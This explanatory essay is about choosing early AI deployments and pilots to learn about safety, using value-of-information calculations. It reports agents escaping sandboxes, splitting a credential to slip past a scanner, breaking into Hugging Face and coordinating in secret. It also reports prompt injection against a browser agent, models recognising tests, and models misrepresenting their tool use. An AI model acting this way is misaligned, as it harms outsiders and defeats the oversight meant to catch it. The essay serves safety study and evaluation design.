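# Choosing early AI deployments to learn the most about safety

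## What early deployment is and why it is used to learn about safety

An early deployment of an AI system is the period in which a limited group of people use it for real work, before its developer makes it widely available. The developer decides who those people are, what they may use the system for, what the system may do without asking, and how closely anyone watches it. These decisions affect both how much harm the system can do in its first weeks or months and what the developer learns in that time. For example, a company that gives a new model to fifty of its own programmers will learn different things from one that gives it to a thousand paying customers or to a hospital. Choosing an early deployment to learn about safety therefore means designing it as an experiment, to get the most useful evidence relative to the harm it risks.

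Developers need to learn from early deployments because laboratory tests don't reliably predict what happens outside the laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review whose writing team included more than 100 independent experts, calls this the "evaluation gap" and argues that understanding a system's risk in practice requires examining real deployments.

### Kinds of deployment

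In the broad sense, deployment means making an AI system available for real work, inside or outside the company that built it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word in much this way, and distinguishes a system from the model inside it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access. Opening ChatGPT to the public is a deployment.

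Legal definitions can be narrower. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a database copy of the state's law on the most powerful models, limits "deploy" to making a model available to a third party, and excludes access whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company's own use of its models falls under separate duties, such as sending the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. On a literal reading, a company could run a small trial with outside testers, mainly to evaluate a model, without "deploying" it. The broad sense is more useful for learning about safety, since a system can show a flaw or do harm no matter who is using it.

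A pilot is a deployment with limits on its users, uses, permissions or duration, which the developer runs to inform a later decision. In August 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, offered 1,000 subscribers a browser extension that let Claude click buttons and fill in forms for them. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* set out a plan to widen access gradually as the company developed stronger safety measures.

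Internal deployment is real use of a system by the developer's own staff or for its own research. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited, monitored internal use of a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and safeguards, and then restored limited access.

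In a staged release, a developer gives progressively wider groups access to a model or to versions of it. The standard example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in successively larger versions. Developers that keep a model on their own servers can instead give access to more users at each step, as Anthropic planned to do with its extension.

In iterative deployment, a company releases a series of increasingly capable systems and uses each to learn how to make the next one safe. OpenAI's work after GPT-3 is an early example. According to *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI built classifiers, programs that sort text by type, to detect content that broke its rules, and then used them to filter its models' training data. OpenAI defends iterative deployment partly on the view that AI progress is continuous, but in *How we think about safety and alignment*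 it calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

### What the developer can vary

Whatever the kind of deployment, the developer has roughly seven things to set.

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | OpenAI published the smallest GPT-2 first and held back the larger ones. |
| Permissions | Claude for Chrome asks for confirmation before it publishes, buys or shares personal data. |
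| Use | OpenAI let a small number of customers generate long texts, to find out when that was safe. |
| Users | Anthropic drew its 1,000 testers from subscribers to its Max plan. |
| Setting | Anthropic looked for testers without safety-critical or otherwise sensitive set-ups. |
| Safeguards | OpenAI limited how much text customers could process and how fast. |
| Duration | OpenAI left about three months between one GPT-2 release and the next. |

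A developer can loosen one of these while tightening another. For example, in May 2019 OpenAI gave selected partners the two largest versions of GPT-2 when the public had only the smaller ones.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral third party, such as a "staged release board", decide who gets early access. That would reveal a wider range of uses. It would also help auditors who depend on the developer for access and may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results.

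### What real use can reveal

Part of the evaluation gap comes from poor tests, and better tests would close that part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which researchers trained models further to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models did. The report infers that some harms surface only during deployment, but the researchers found these errors in controlled experiments, so the study is stronger evidence that the usual benchmarks are inadequate than that the public should be exposed. Another example in the report better supports learning from real use. Across more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically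 unsafe or ambiguous answers.

Users with their own ideas about how to use a system are among the things that are hard for any laboratory to supply. In February 2023, Microsoft opened a chat version of its search engine Bing to a limited group of testers, who were in more than 169 countries according to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*. Within about a week, Microsoft had noticed people using the chatbot for social entertainment and had found that conversations of 15 or more questions could lead to unhelpful answers in the wrong tone, according to Neowin's *71% users upvoted AI-powered responses by the new Bing*. A professional tester has little reason to chat with a search engine for that long.

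Attackers are harder still to simulate, because they adapt. The main worry about Claude for Chrome was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email to trick the AI into harmful actions. In one test, a malicious email contained a request to delete messages for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted them without asking the user. Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, and the attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, the rate fell from 35.7% to zero. These figures cover only attacks that Anthropic had already thought of. Anthropic said it ran the pilot partly because attackers invent new ones, though a product with 1,000 users may not attract many attackers either.

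Long tasks create a different problem, since a model that keeps trying for hours has more chances to do something nobody wanted. OpenAI had told its long-running model to post some results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the task's public instructions asked for results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the software enclosure meant to block outside access, and posted the results to GitHub. On another occasion, a scanner blocked the model after detecting an access credential, so the model split the credential into two fragments and reassembled them while the program ran. Each such step can look acceptable to a monitor that checks actions one at a time.

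The GitHub incident happened during an internal evaluation on a public benchmark. Exposing the behaviour required a long run and a way out of the test environment, but not customers. OpenAI later turned the failures into new tests, which suggests that a laboratory could have looked for them earlier if anyone had known what to look for.

The same incident shows how a system's actions combine with those of other people and other software. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but this could not reverse the spread of the method, because other participants had already seen the submission and used the method in their own entries. One of these entries came from Claude Opus 4.7, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, and it credited the source.

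### From GPT-2 to the OpenAI API

Releasing a language model in steps to study the effects goes back to February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, which produced unusually coherent text. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. The company withheld the full model and published a much smaller one, calling the decision an experiment. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) noted that some researchers thought this a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt.

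OpenAI released the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in February, the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the 1.5-billion version in November. (It first gave the smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and both sets of figures are still used.) OpenAI spaced out the releases to allow time for study. By August, four research partners were examining the larger models, and OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million version, could change its plan to release the last one.

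Most of what OpenAI learned came from those partners and its own researchers. In a survey by a team at Cornell University, the largest model's text scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the next size down. The small difference made OpenAI more inclined to publish the largest model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's output, which the company judged too low to rely on alone.

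OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" from the public releases. This is weak evidence of safety, because anyone could download the model's weights (its trained parameters) and run it privately, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Holding the model back also gained only limited time. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Larger models from other developers had appeared by November, when OpenAI completed the staged release, partly to give others a test case of the whole process. A staged release can also fail more abruptly if the weights leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer, Stability AI, first offered access to a hosted version.

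In June 2020 OpenAI switched to offering its models through an API, which lets outside programmers send requests to a model on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI could now review what customers planned to build, limit their usage, look for abuse and cut off their access. It first offered GPT-3 to a small group in a private beta.

Two years of deployment changed OpenAI's view of how people misuse its models. It had expected influence operations, and had designed its rules and detection around risks such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malicious software from Codex, its model for writing code. It stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had either not anticipated these uses or not expected them to be so common.

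One pilot led OpenAI to change a rule of thumb about text length. The company had capped the length of its models' output because past influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles. It then ran a pilot study of long-form generation and found that the caps had little effect on violations of its policies. OpenAI came to believe that short posts that amplify misleading content could be the greater risk, though the pilot's finding alone does not show this.

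This evidence covers only the misuse that OpenAI detected. A spammer who sends thousands of similar advertisements is probably easier to notice than a skilled propagandist who sends a few careful requests, and OpenAI itself asked which incidents it might be missing. So although OpenAI's experience shows that its forecast was incomplete, it does not show that influence operations were rare.

### Why the most informative uses are often the most dangerous

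Spam was mild enough that OpenAI could learn about it by watching it happen. For more serious harms, the uses that would reveal the most are often the ones that can cause the harm. For example, the most direct way to test whether a browser agent will resist a trick that empties a bank account is to let it use real bank accounts. Anthropic instead blocked Claude for Chrome from financial sites and discouraged its use with legal, medical or other sensitive information. Those limits protected the testers, but they also meant that the pilot could provide little evidence about the settings where a successful attack would do the most harm.

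Permissions and safeguards pose the same problem. If a person must approve every purchase, a bad purchase is unlikely to go through, but nobody sees what would have happened without the approval. Early deployments differ a great deal in how much a developer learns for a given risk, so the choice among them matters. OpenAI's pilot of long texts, for example, involved a few customers and probably carried little risk, but it showed that an assumption behind one of OpenAI's safeguards was wrong.

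### Other reasons for releasing early

Safety is rarely the only motive for early deployment. Early users pay for access. BGR's *Anthropic Just Launched A Claude Agent For The Chrome Browser* reports that testers needed a subscription costing $100 or $200 a month. Users also report faults and ask for features, which is much of what Microsoft wanted from the Bing preview. Competition is another motive. Anthropic said that the arrival of other browser agents made its work "especially urgent", and the technology news site VentureBeat reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had already released similar systems to broader groups of users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a developer who delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals.

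None of this prevents a company from learning about safety, but it makes an announcement poor evidence that the company set out to do so. The design of the release is better evidence. A developer that wants to learn can state beforehand what it does not know and which decision the answer would change. It also needs to be able to monitor the deployment and stop it. OpenAI showed that it could stop its internal deployment when it paused access after the model misbehaved. Anthropic ran a small pilot with a clear aim, to find out which attacks appear in real browsing and get past the safeguards. But the company said only that it wanted attack rates "much closer to zero" before making the extension more widely available, and did not give a target figure.

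## Finding out what can be learned before anyone is exposed

A developer planning an early deployment can start by listing its open questions about the system's safety, and then answer every one it can without exposing anyone. This works only if the questions are specific. "Is this agent safe?" is too broad to suggest a method. Whether the agent can find and exploit an unknown flaw in a web browser is a question about ability, which engineers can test on their own machines. If the developer has an earlier model in service, it may be able to use past conversations to estimate how often the agent will, in ordinary use, say that it has finished a task when it has not. Learning what people will ask of the agent once it can spend their money may have to wait for a pilot, because nobody has used the system that way yet.

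| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test: the developer sets the model tasks with checkable results | That the model can do something, such as write a working cyberattack | How often people would ask for this, and whether the model would do it unasked |
| Red-teaming: people or programs try to make the system misbehave | That a particular attack gets past the safeguards | Which attacks the testers missed, and how often real attackers would succeed |
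| Replay of past use: the new model answers messages from old conversations | Roughly how often known failures would occur in familiar kinds of use | New kinds of use, users' reactions and very rare failures |

### Capability tests and red-teaming

Capability tests can settle some serious questions before any customer uses a model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company judged whether its Astra model had reached a "Critical" level of hacking ability, where a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6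 Sol. Experts then used Astra to look for flaws in a hardened browser and operating system, and it found unknown ones and built attacks from them. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, and a customer pilot would have added little evidence on that question.

Success in such a test proves that the model has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence that the ability is missing, since the model might have succeeded with better tools or more time.

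Red-teaming is a search for ways around the safeguards. OpenAI gave more than 100 outside testers access to successive versions of GPT-4o for several months before launching it, according to the company's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The testers came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. OpenAI now also uses automated attackers. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber "jailbreaks" (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

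That is good evidence that Astra resists these attacks better. The success rate of real attacks could still differ from 8.5%, because OpenAI chose the attacks it tested and has other safeguards behind the model's refusals. A real attacker who finds one method that works can also reuse it many times.

### Replaying past conversations

Neither method shows how often a model will misbehave when ordinary people use it for ordinary things. OpenAI's answer is Deployment Simulation, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe and test. It has five steps:

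1. The researchers take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep the conversation up to each message and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and fix the instructions by which an AI grader will count each one. They then freeze the resulting rates as forecasts.
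5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations and compare the rates with the forecasts.

For example, GPT-5.4 presented uncertain information as certain in 339 of every 100,000 simulated replies, and that rate became the forecast. The real rate was 247 per 100,000. Freezing the graders matters because a team that redefined "uncertain" after release could make almost any forecast look good.

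The study drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, ranging from harassment and sexual content to lying about the results of a web search or other tool. The researchers used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, outside programmers' use of the models, OpenAI's coding product Codex and any chat with an attached file. The results therefore describe fairly simple consumer use.

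The team made blind forecasts only for GPT-5.4. It registered the first set on March 6, 2026, before the launch. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the launch but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. For the earlier models, the team worked out afterwards what the method would have forecast.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Deployment Simulation did best at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Across three releases and nine categories of disallowed content, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" tests, which reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave, got it right in 7 (54%).

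The details make this gap less impressive. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremist content, where every model had scored zero, so the tests predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times. A developer also cannot know before release which rates will change a lot, so it cannot tell which forecasts are reliable.

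OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of actual rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, simply assuming that each rate would stay where it had been with GPT-5.2 took much less work and did about as well. Deployment Simulation beat this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, and the paper found no overall gain (p ≈ 0.66). The forecasts registered before launch had done no better.

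Two categories show how the gains and losses cancelled out. GPT-5.2 had lied about its tools 65 times per 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast 198 for GPT-5.4 and the real figure was 207, a threefold rise that the assumption of no change missed. For made-up facts, however, the simulation forecast 127 when the real figure was 322, and GPT-5.2's rate of 268 would have been much closer. The simulation was more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less.

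The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum while acting as if it had searched for information. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The old rate was 11, so the simulation forecast a fall when the rate actually rose. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that their audit would have caught it before that model's release. It was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations from this period, so the evidence that the audit works comes from one fairly common behaviour.

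To find the source of these errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. Because the model and the conversations matched the real deployment, any remaining error had to come from the simulated environment. They compared this with GPT-5.4's replay of GPT-5.2's conversations to see how much the change in how people used the model mattered. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main problem was that the simulation generated replies with different software from the live product's, which they have since corrected.

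This is encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do. But the 2.5-fold figure comes from two similar chat models released a few months apart. The shift in use could matter much more after a major change to the product.

Agents are harder to replay because their work depends on files, websites and programs that may have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on the live versions could cause the harm that the developer is trying to predict. OpenAI had a second model simulate the responses of the agent's tools, with help from the original records, a copy of the code and read-only connections. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When another model was asked which of two sessions was real, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. That fell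 to 11.6% when the simulator did not have the extra help. The simulated sessions were therefore realistic, but the researchers did not check their forecasts for a new agent against its later behaviour.

### Whether the model knows that it is a test

A test is a poor guide to a model's ordinary behaviour if the model recognises the test and acts differently. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". To measure it, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use.

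| Source of the record | Share that GPT-5.2 classified as a test |
|---|---|
| Conventional tests | 98.9–100%, depending on the type |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.12% |
| Real conversations | 5.38% |

Conventional tests were often recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions. In tests for scheming, GPT-5.2's written reasoning explicitly identified the situation as an alignment test 26.8% of the time, compared with 0.018% in real conversations and 0.007% in simulated ones.

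However, GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations here. Before a release, a new model has to continue conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, which could reveal that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such clues by having a new model rewrite up to the last nine messages. The identity of the original model still explained 8% to 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed. They also found that the newest model in each of three companies' model families was the best at telling tests from real use, so later models may recognize a simulation that today's models mistake for real use.

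*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) stresses that recognising a test, saying so and acting on it are separate things. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six models whose weights are public. They could use each model's internal activity to tell test prompts from real ones better than chance. But when they gave the models an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which responses contained one. So when a model doesn't mention being tested, a developer cannot conclude that it mistook the test for real use.

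Awareness of being tested can also change what a model does. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* cites experiments in which researchers changed how a model responded to harmful requests by altering its internal representation of being in a test. Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was in a test. A developer may then have to reopen a question it had considered settled.

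### Replay without private conversations

Outside auditors usually cannot see a company's chat logs, but they can instead use WildChat, a public dataset of about a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built it by offering people free use of ChatGPT if they agreed to share their chats anonymously.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three newer models. Forecasts from these replays were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts also identified which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, but only 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such forecasts might help an auditor notice a large problem, but they are a weak basis for choosing between two similar models.

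The method did worst on the failures most closely tied to agents. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, identified six such categories, including false claims to have finished a task, and found errors about 37 times larger in these than in the others. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Outsiders also cannot normally read a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader increased the average error for misalignment only modestly, from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but reduced the accuracy of judgements about concealed uncertainty much more.

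### When a test exposes outsiders

A test is one of the safer methods only if its effects stay inside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent must break into software inside an isolated environment. Agents got out of that environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

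OpenAI invited outside researchers to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they looked for a way to cheat. The attackers' main aim seemed to be to learn how the test's scoring worked, whereas OpenAI's first statement (OpenAI, 2026) said that the models were after the test's solutions.

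METR's account is fuller, but it has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand very long records to analyse, so they relied heavily on AI agents they considered often unreliable. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside their remit.

The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI said the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. None of these outsiders had agreed to take part in a test, unlike volunteers in a pilot, who at least know they are using something new.

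They also had less protection than OpenAI's customers. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it was not running the systems that monitor models' reasoning elsewhere at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. If these estimates, which OpenAI made itself and with hindsight, are roughly right, the stripped-down test was more dangerous than normal use and a poor guide to how the finished product would behave.

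A developer can often measure a model's full ability without giving up all protection. Blocking dangerous actions would distort the result, but a monitor that only alerts staff would not. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever it tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It has also built a safer test based on the incident, with decoy targets placed around the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after the decoys in 56% of runs and that Astra never did. Astra's result would be less reassuring if the model recognised that the targets were decoys.

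### What is left for real use

The clearest reason to move on to a pilot is that the model will have new permissions. Replay uses messages that people wrote to a system with older permissions, and Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about large changes in what a model can do. A company that lets a model act in customers' browsers for the first time has no past sessions to replay. A small pilot can supply some, which the company can then replay with the next version before anyone uses it.

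People also find new uses for a more capable model, even if its permissions stay the same. The developer can guess at these uses and write tests for them, but can't tell from old conversations how common each will become. New tools, world events and the time of year can also change the mix of uses.

Replay also misses how users adapt, because it stops after one reply. A user who gets a refusal may rephrase the request until something works, and one who has had a month of good answers may stop checking them. The OpenAI team simulated several turns and saw no meaningful improvement in its forecasts, but a few simulated turns cannot show how habits change over weeks.

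Replays can also miss very rare failures because they include too few conversations. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million. A small pilot is even less likely to reveal it, since it will usually produce far fewer conversations. If such a failure could be catastrophic, the developer needs to look for it with red-teaming and targeted tests, and cannot treat its absence from a pilot as evidence that the system is free of it.

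## Weighing what a pilot would teach against the harm it risks

Once a developer knows which questions only real use can answer, it still has to decide whether a pilot is worth the risk and which pilot to run. Decision theory lets it compare what a pilot would teach and the harm it risks on one scale. The value of information is how much better a decision will turn out, on average, if the developer gets the pilot's evidence before deciding. The developer can then subtract the harm it risks by collecting that evidence.

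### What evidence is worth

Raiffa and Schlaifer developed the method for decisions about sampling in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961, reissued in 2000), and Howard's "Information Value Theory" (1966) is another early account. Health economists now use it to decide which studies are worth funding. According to *Using social values in the prioritization of research*, ecologists have used it to decide when to stop monitoring a species and act.

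To write the idea as a formula, let *a* be an action, such as releasing a system or holding it back. Let *s* be the unknown fact that matters, such as whether the system has a serious flaw. U(a, s) is how good the outcome is if the developer takes action *a* when *s* is true, and E is an average over the possible facts, in which likelier ones count for more. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, give a definition equivalent to this one:

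Value of perfect information = E[maxₐ U(a, s)] − maxₐ E[U(a, s)]

In the first term, the developer picks the best action after learning the truth, while in the second it has to pick one action without knowing the truth.

A pilot gives only imperfect evidence. If *z* is a result that the pilot might produce, and P(z) is the probability of that result, then:

Value of sample information = Σ P(z) × maxₐ E[U(a, s) | z] − maxₐ E[U(a, s)]

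The sum covers every possible result, and E[U(a, s) | z] is the average outcome after the developer takes result *z* into account. Jackson and colleagues then subtract the cost of the study. A pilot also takes money and time, but its main downside for safety is the harm it may do, so its net value is the value of sample information minus the expected harm.

In an invented example, a company has built an AI agent that shops and books travel in a user's browser, and it thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent has a serious flaw. Releasing the agent widely would be worth +100 points if it is sound and −600 if it is flawed. Holding it back is worth 0, although waiting can also teach a developer something, as *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models.

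Without more evidence, releasing the agent is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 600 = −40 on average, so the company holds it back and gets 0. With perfect information, the company would release the agent only if it was sound, which is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80 on average. Perfect information is therefore worth 80 − 0 = 80, and no evidence can be worth more than that (*Value of Information*, 2017). The company can reject any pilot with an expected harm above 80 without working out how much it would learn.

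The same calculation can compare the value of answering different questions. Suppose the 20% consists of a 12% chance that web pages can hijack the agent and an 8% chance that it makes payments nobody wanted, and that it never has both flaws. If the company could learn only about hijacking, it would release the agent if pages can't hijack it. The remaining 8% risk would leave a value of 80 − 0.08 × 600 = 32. Learning only about payments would be worth 80 − 0.12 × 600 = 8. Hijacking is one and a half times as likely as bad payments, but learning about it is worth four times as much. Learning about both is worth 80, twice the sum of the separate values, because each answer is more useful when the company can also rule out the other risk.

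### When evidence is worth nothing

Evidence is useful for a decision only if some possible result would change that decision. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a policy to cut traffic pollution, which is worth adopting only if it prevents more than 500 strokes a year. Their model predicts about 375, so the current decision is not to adopt it. Further research is useful only because the true number could plausibly be as high as 800. If it could not be above 450, more research might improve the estimate but would not change the decision.

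De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, prove in general that information is worth zero when some action that was best beforehand is still best after every possible result. Otherwise it is worth more than zero.

The possible gain and loss from releasing the browser agent balance when the chance of a flaw is one in seven, or about 14.3%, so the company should release it if the chance is lower. A pilot might catch 30% of serious flaws and give a false alarm for 5% of sound agents. If it found nothing, the chance of a flaw would fall from 20% to 15.6%, which is still too high. If it raised an alarm, the chance would rise to 60%. The company would hold the agent back in both cases, so the pilot is worth nothing for this decision, even though it has a real chance of finding a serious flaw.

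That conclusion holds only if the company has just two options. Developers also run pilots to find out what to fix. If the company could repair any flaw it found and then release a product worth 50, this weak pilot would be worth 0.2 × 0.3 × 50 = 3 points. A developer therefore needs to list its actual options before it dismisses a pilot.

A company also has to be willing to act on what it finds. *Evaluating the relative contribution of data sources in a Bayesian analysis* (2020) points out that the standard calculation assumes the same prior beliefs and model when planning and when the data arrive. If a company plans to stop when it finds a flaw but then dismisses every warning sign, its pilot has no value and still causes harm.

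### Three possible pilots

Suppose the company could pilot the browser agent with its own staff, with customers who volunteer, or at a partner hospital that would use it to order supplies and book patients' transport. A pilot's detection probability is the chance that it reveals a serious flaw if the agent has one, and a false alarm is a result that points to a serious flaw when there is none.

| Pilot | Detection probability | False-alarm probability | Harm if the agent is flawed |
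|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 0.5 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Volunteers | 0.8 | 0.10 | 30 |
| Hospital | 0.9 | 0.10 | 150 |

Piloting the agent with staff risks little harm, because they know it is experimental and the company can correct most mistakes. But they miss half of the agent's flaws, perhaps because they use it too carefully. For simplicity, we assume that a pilot of a sound agent does no harm.

With the volunteers, there is a 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% chance that the agent is sound and the pilot raises no alarm, and a 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% chance that the agent is flawed and the volunteers miss it. If the company releases only after a clean result, it gets 0.72 × 100 − 0.04 × 600 = 48 points on average. If there is an alarm, the chance of a flaw is two in three, so the company holds the agent back and gets 0. It would also have got 0 without the pilot, so the evidence is worth 48 points. The expected harm is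 0.2 × 30 = 6, which leaves a net value of 42.

| Pilot | Value of information | Expected harm | Net value | Information per unit of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 16 | 1 | 15 | 16 |
| Volunteers | 48 | 6 | 42 | 8 |
| Hospital | 60 | 30 | 30 | 2 |

The hospital pilot gives the best evidence, but it adds only 12 points of information over the volunteer pilot while adding 24 points of harm. The volunteer pilot has the highest net value, and the staff pilot gives the most information per unit of harm. If the company could repair flaws as before, each detection would be worth an extra 50 points, but the pilots would still rank in the same order by net value.

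The table leaves out any effect of the pilot on the agent's later risks. Good published a theorem in 1967 showing that free evidence can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average, but *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists conditions under which this fails. One is that other people may react to the search for information. Criminals could study the browser agent during a public pilot and have working attacks ready for the wide release. The developer would have to count that as a harm of the pilot, and it could be larger in a pilot with volunteers than in one with staff.

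### Harm budgets and single choices

Information per unit of harm is the better guide when a developer has a fixed limit on total expected harm and many separate things to learn. Suppose the company has six unrelated products, each with the same odds as the browser agent, and its board will accept a total expected harm of 6. A staff pilot for each product would reach that limit and produce information worth 6 × 16 = 96. One volunteer pilot would also reach the limit but produce information worth 48.

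With only one product, the company can't get six staff pilots' worth of evidence. It could repeat the staff pilot, but the same people doing the same work would probably miss the same flaws. If it must choose one pilot, it should compare net values. Choosing the staff pilot for its better ratio would give up 27 points to avoid 5 points of expected harm. The ratio can also favour trivial pilots. A pilot with a value of 0.2 and an expected harm of 0.01 would have a ratio of 20, higher than any of the three, but would teach the company almost nothing.

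The two measures agree if the company looks at each increase in harm separately. Moving from staff to volunteers adds 32 points of information and 5 points of harm, which is worthwhile. Moving from volunteers to the hospital adds less information than harm, so the company should stop at the volunteers.

All this assumes that the company can measure harm and benefit in the same units. Health economics has a convention for this. Jackson and colleagues report that NICE, the body that advises England's health service on treatments, values a year of life in good health at about £20,000 to £30,000. AI developers have no agreed rate for harms such as a leaked medical record, but a developer can still work out how heavily it would have to weight harm for its decision to change. In the example, a pilot with volunteers is better than one with staff unless the company weights harm in the pilot more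 than 6.4 times as heavily as the benefits.

### Running one pilot before another

The company could do both, starting with staff and going on to volunteers only if the staff find no flaws.

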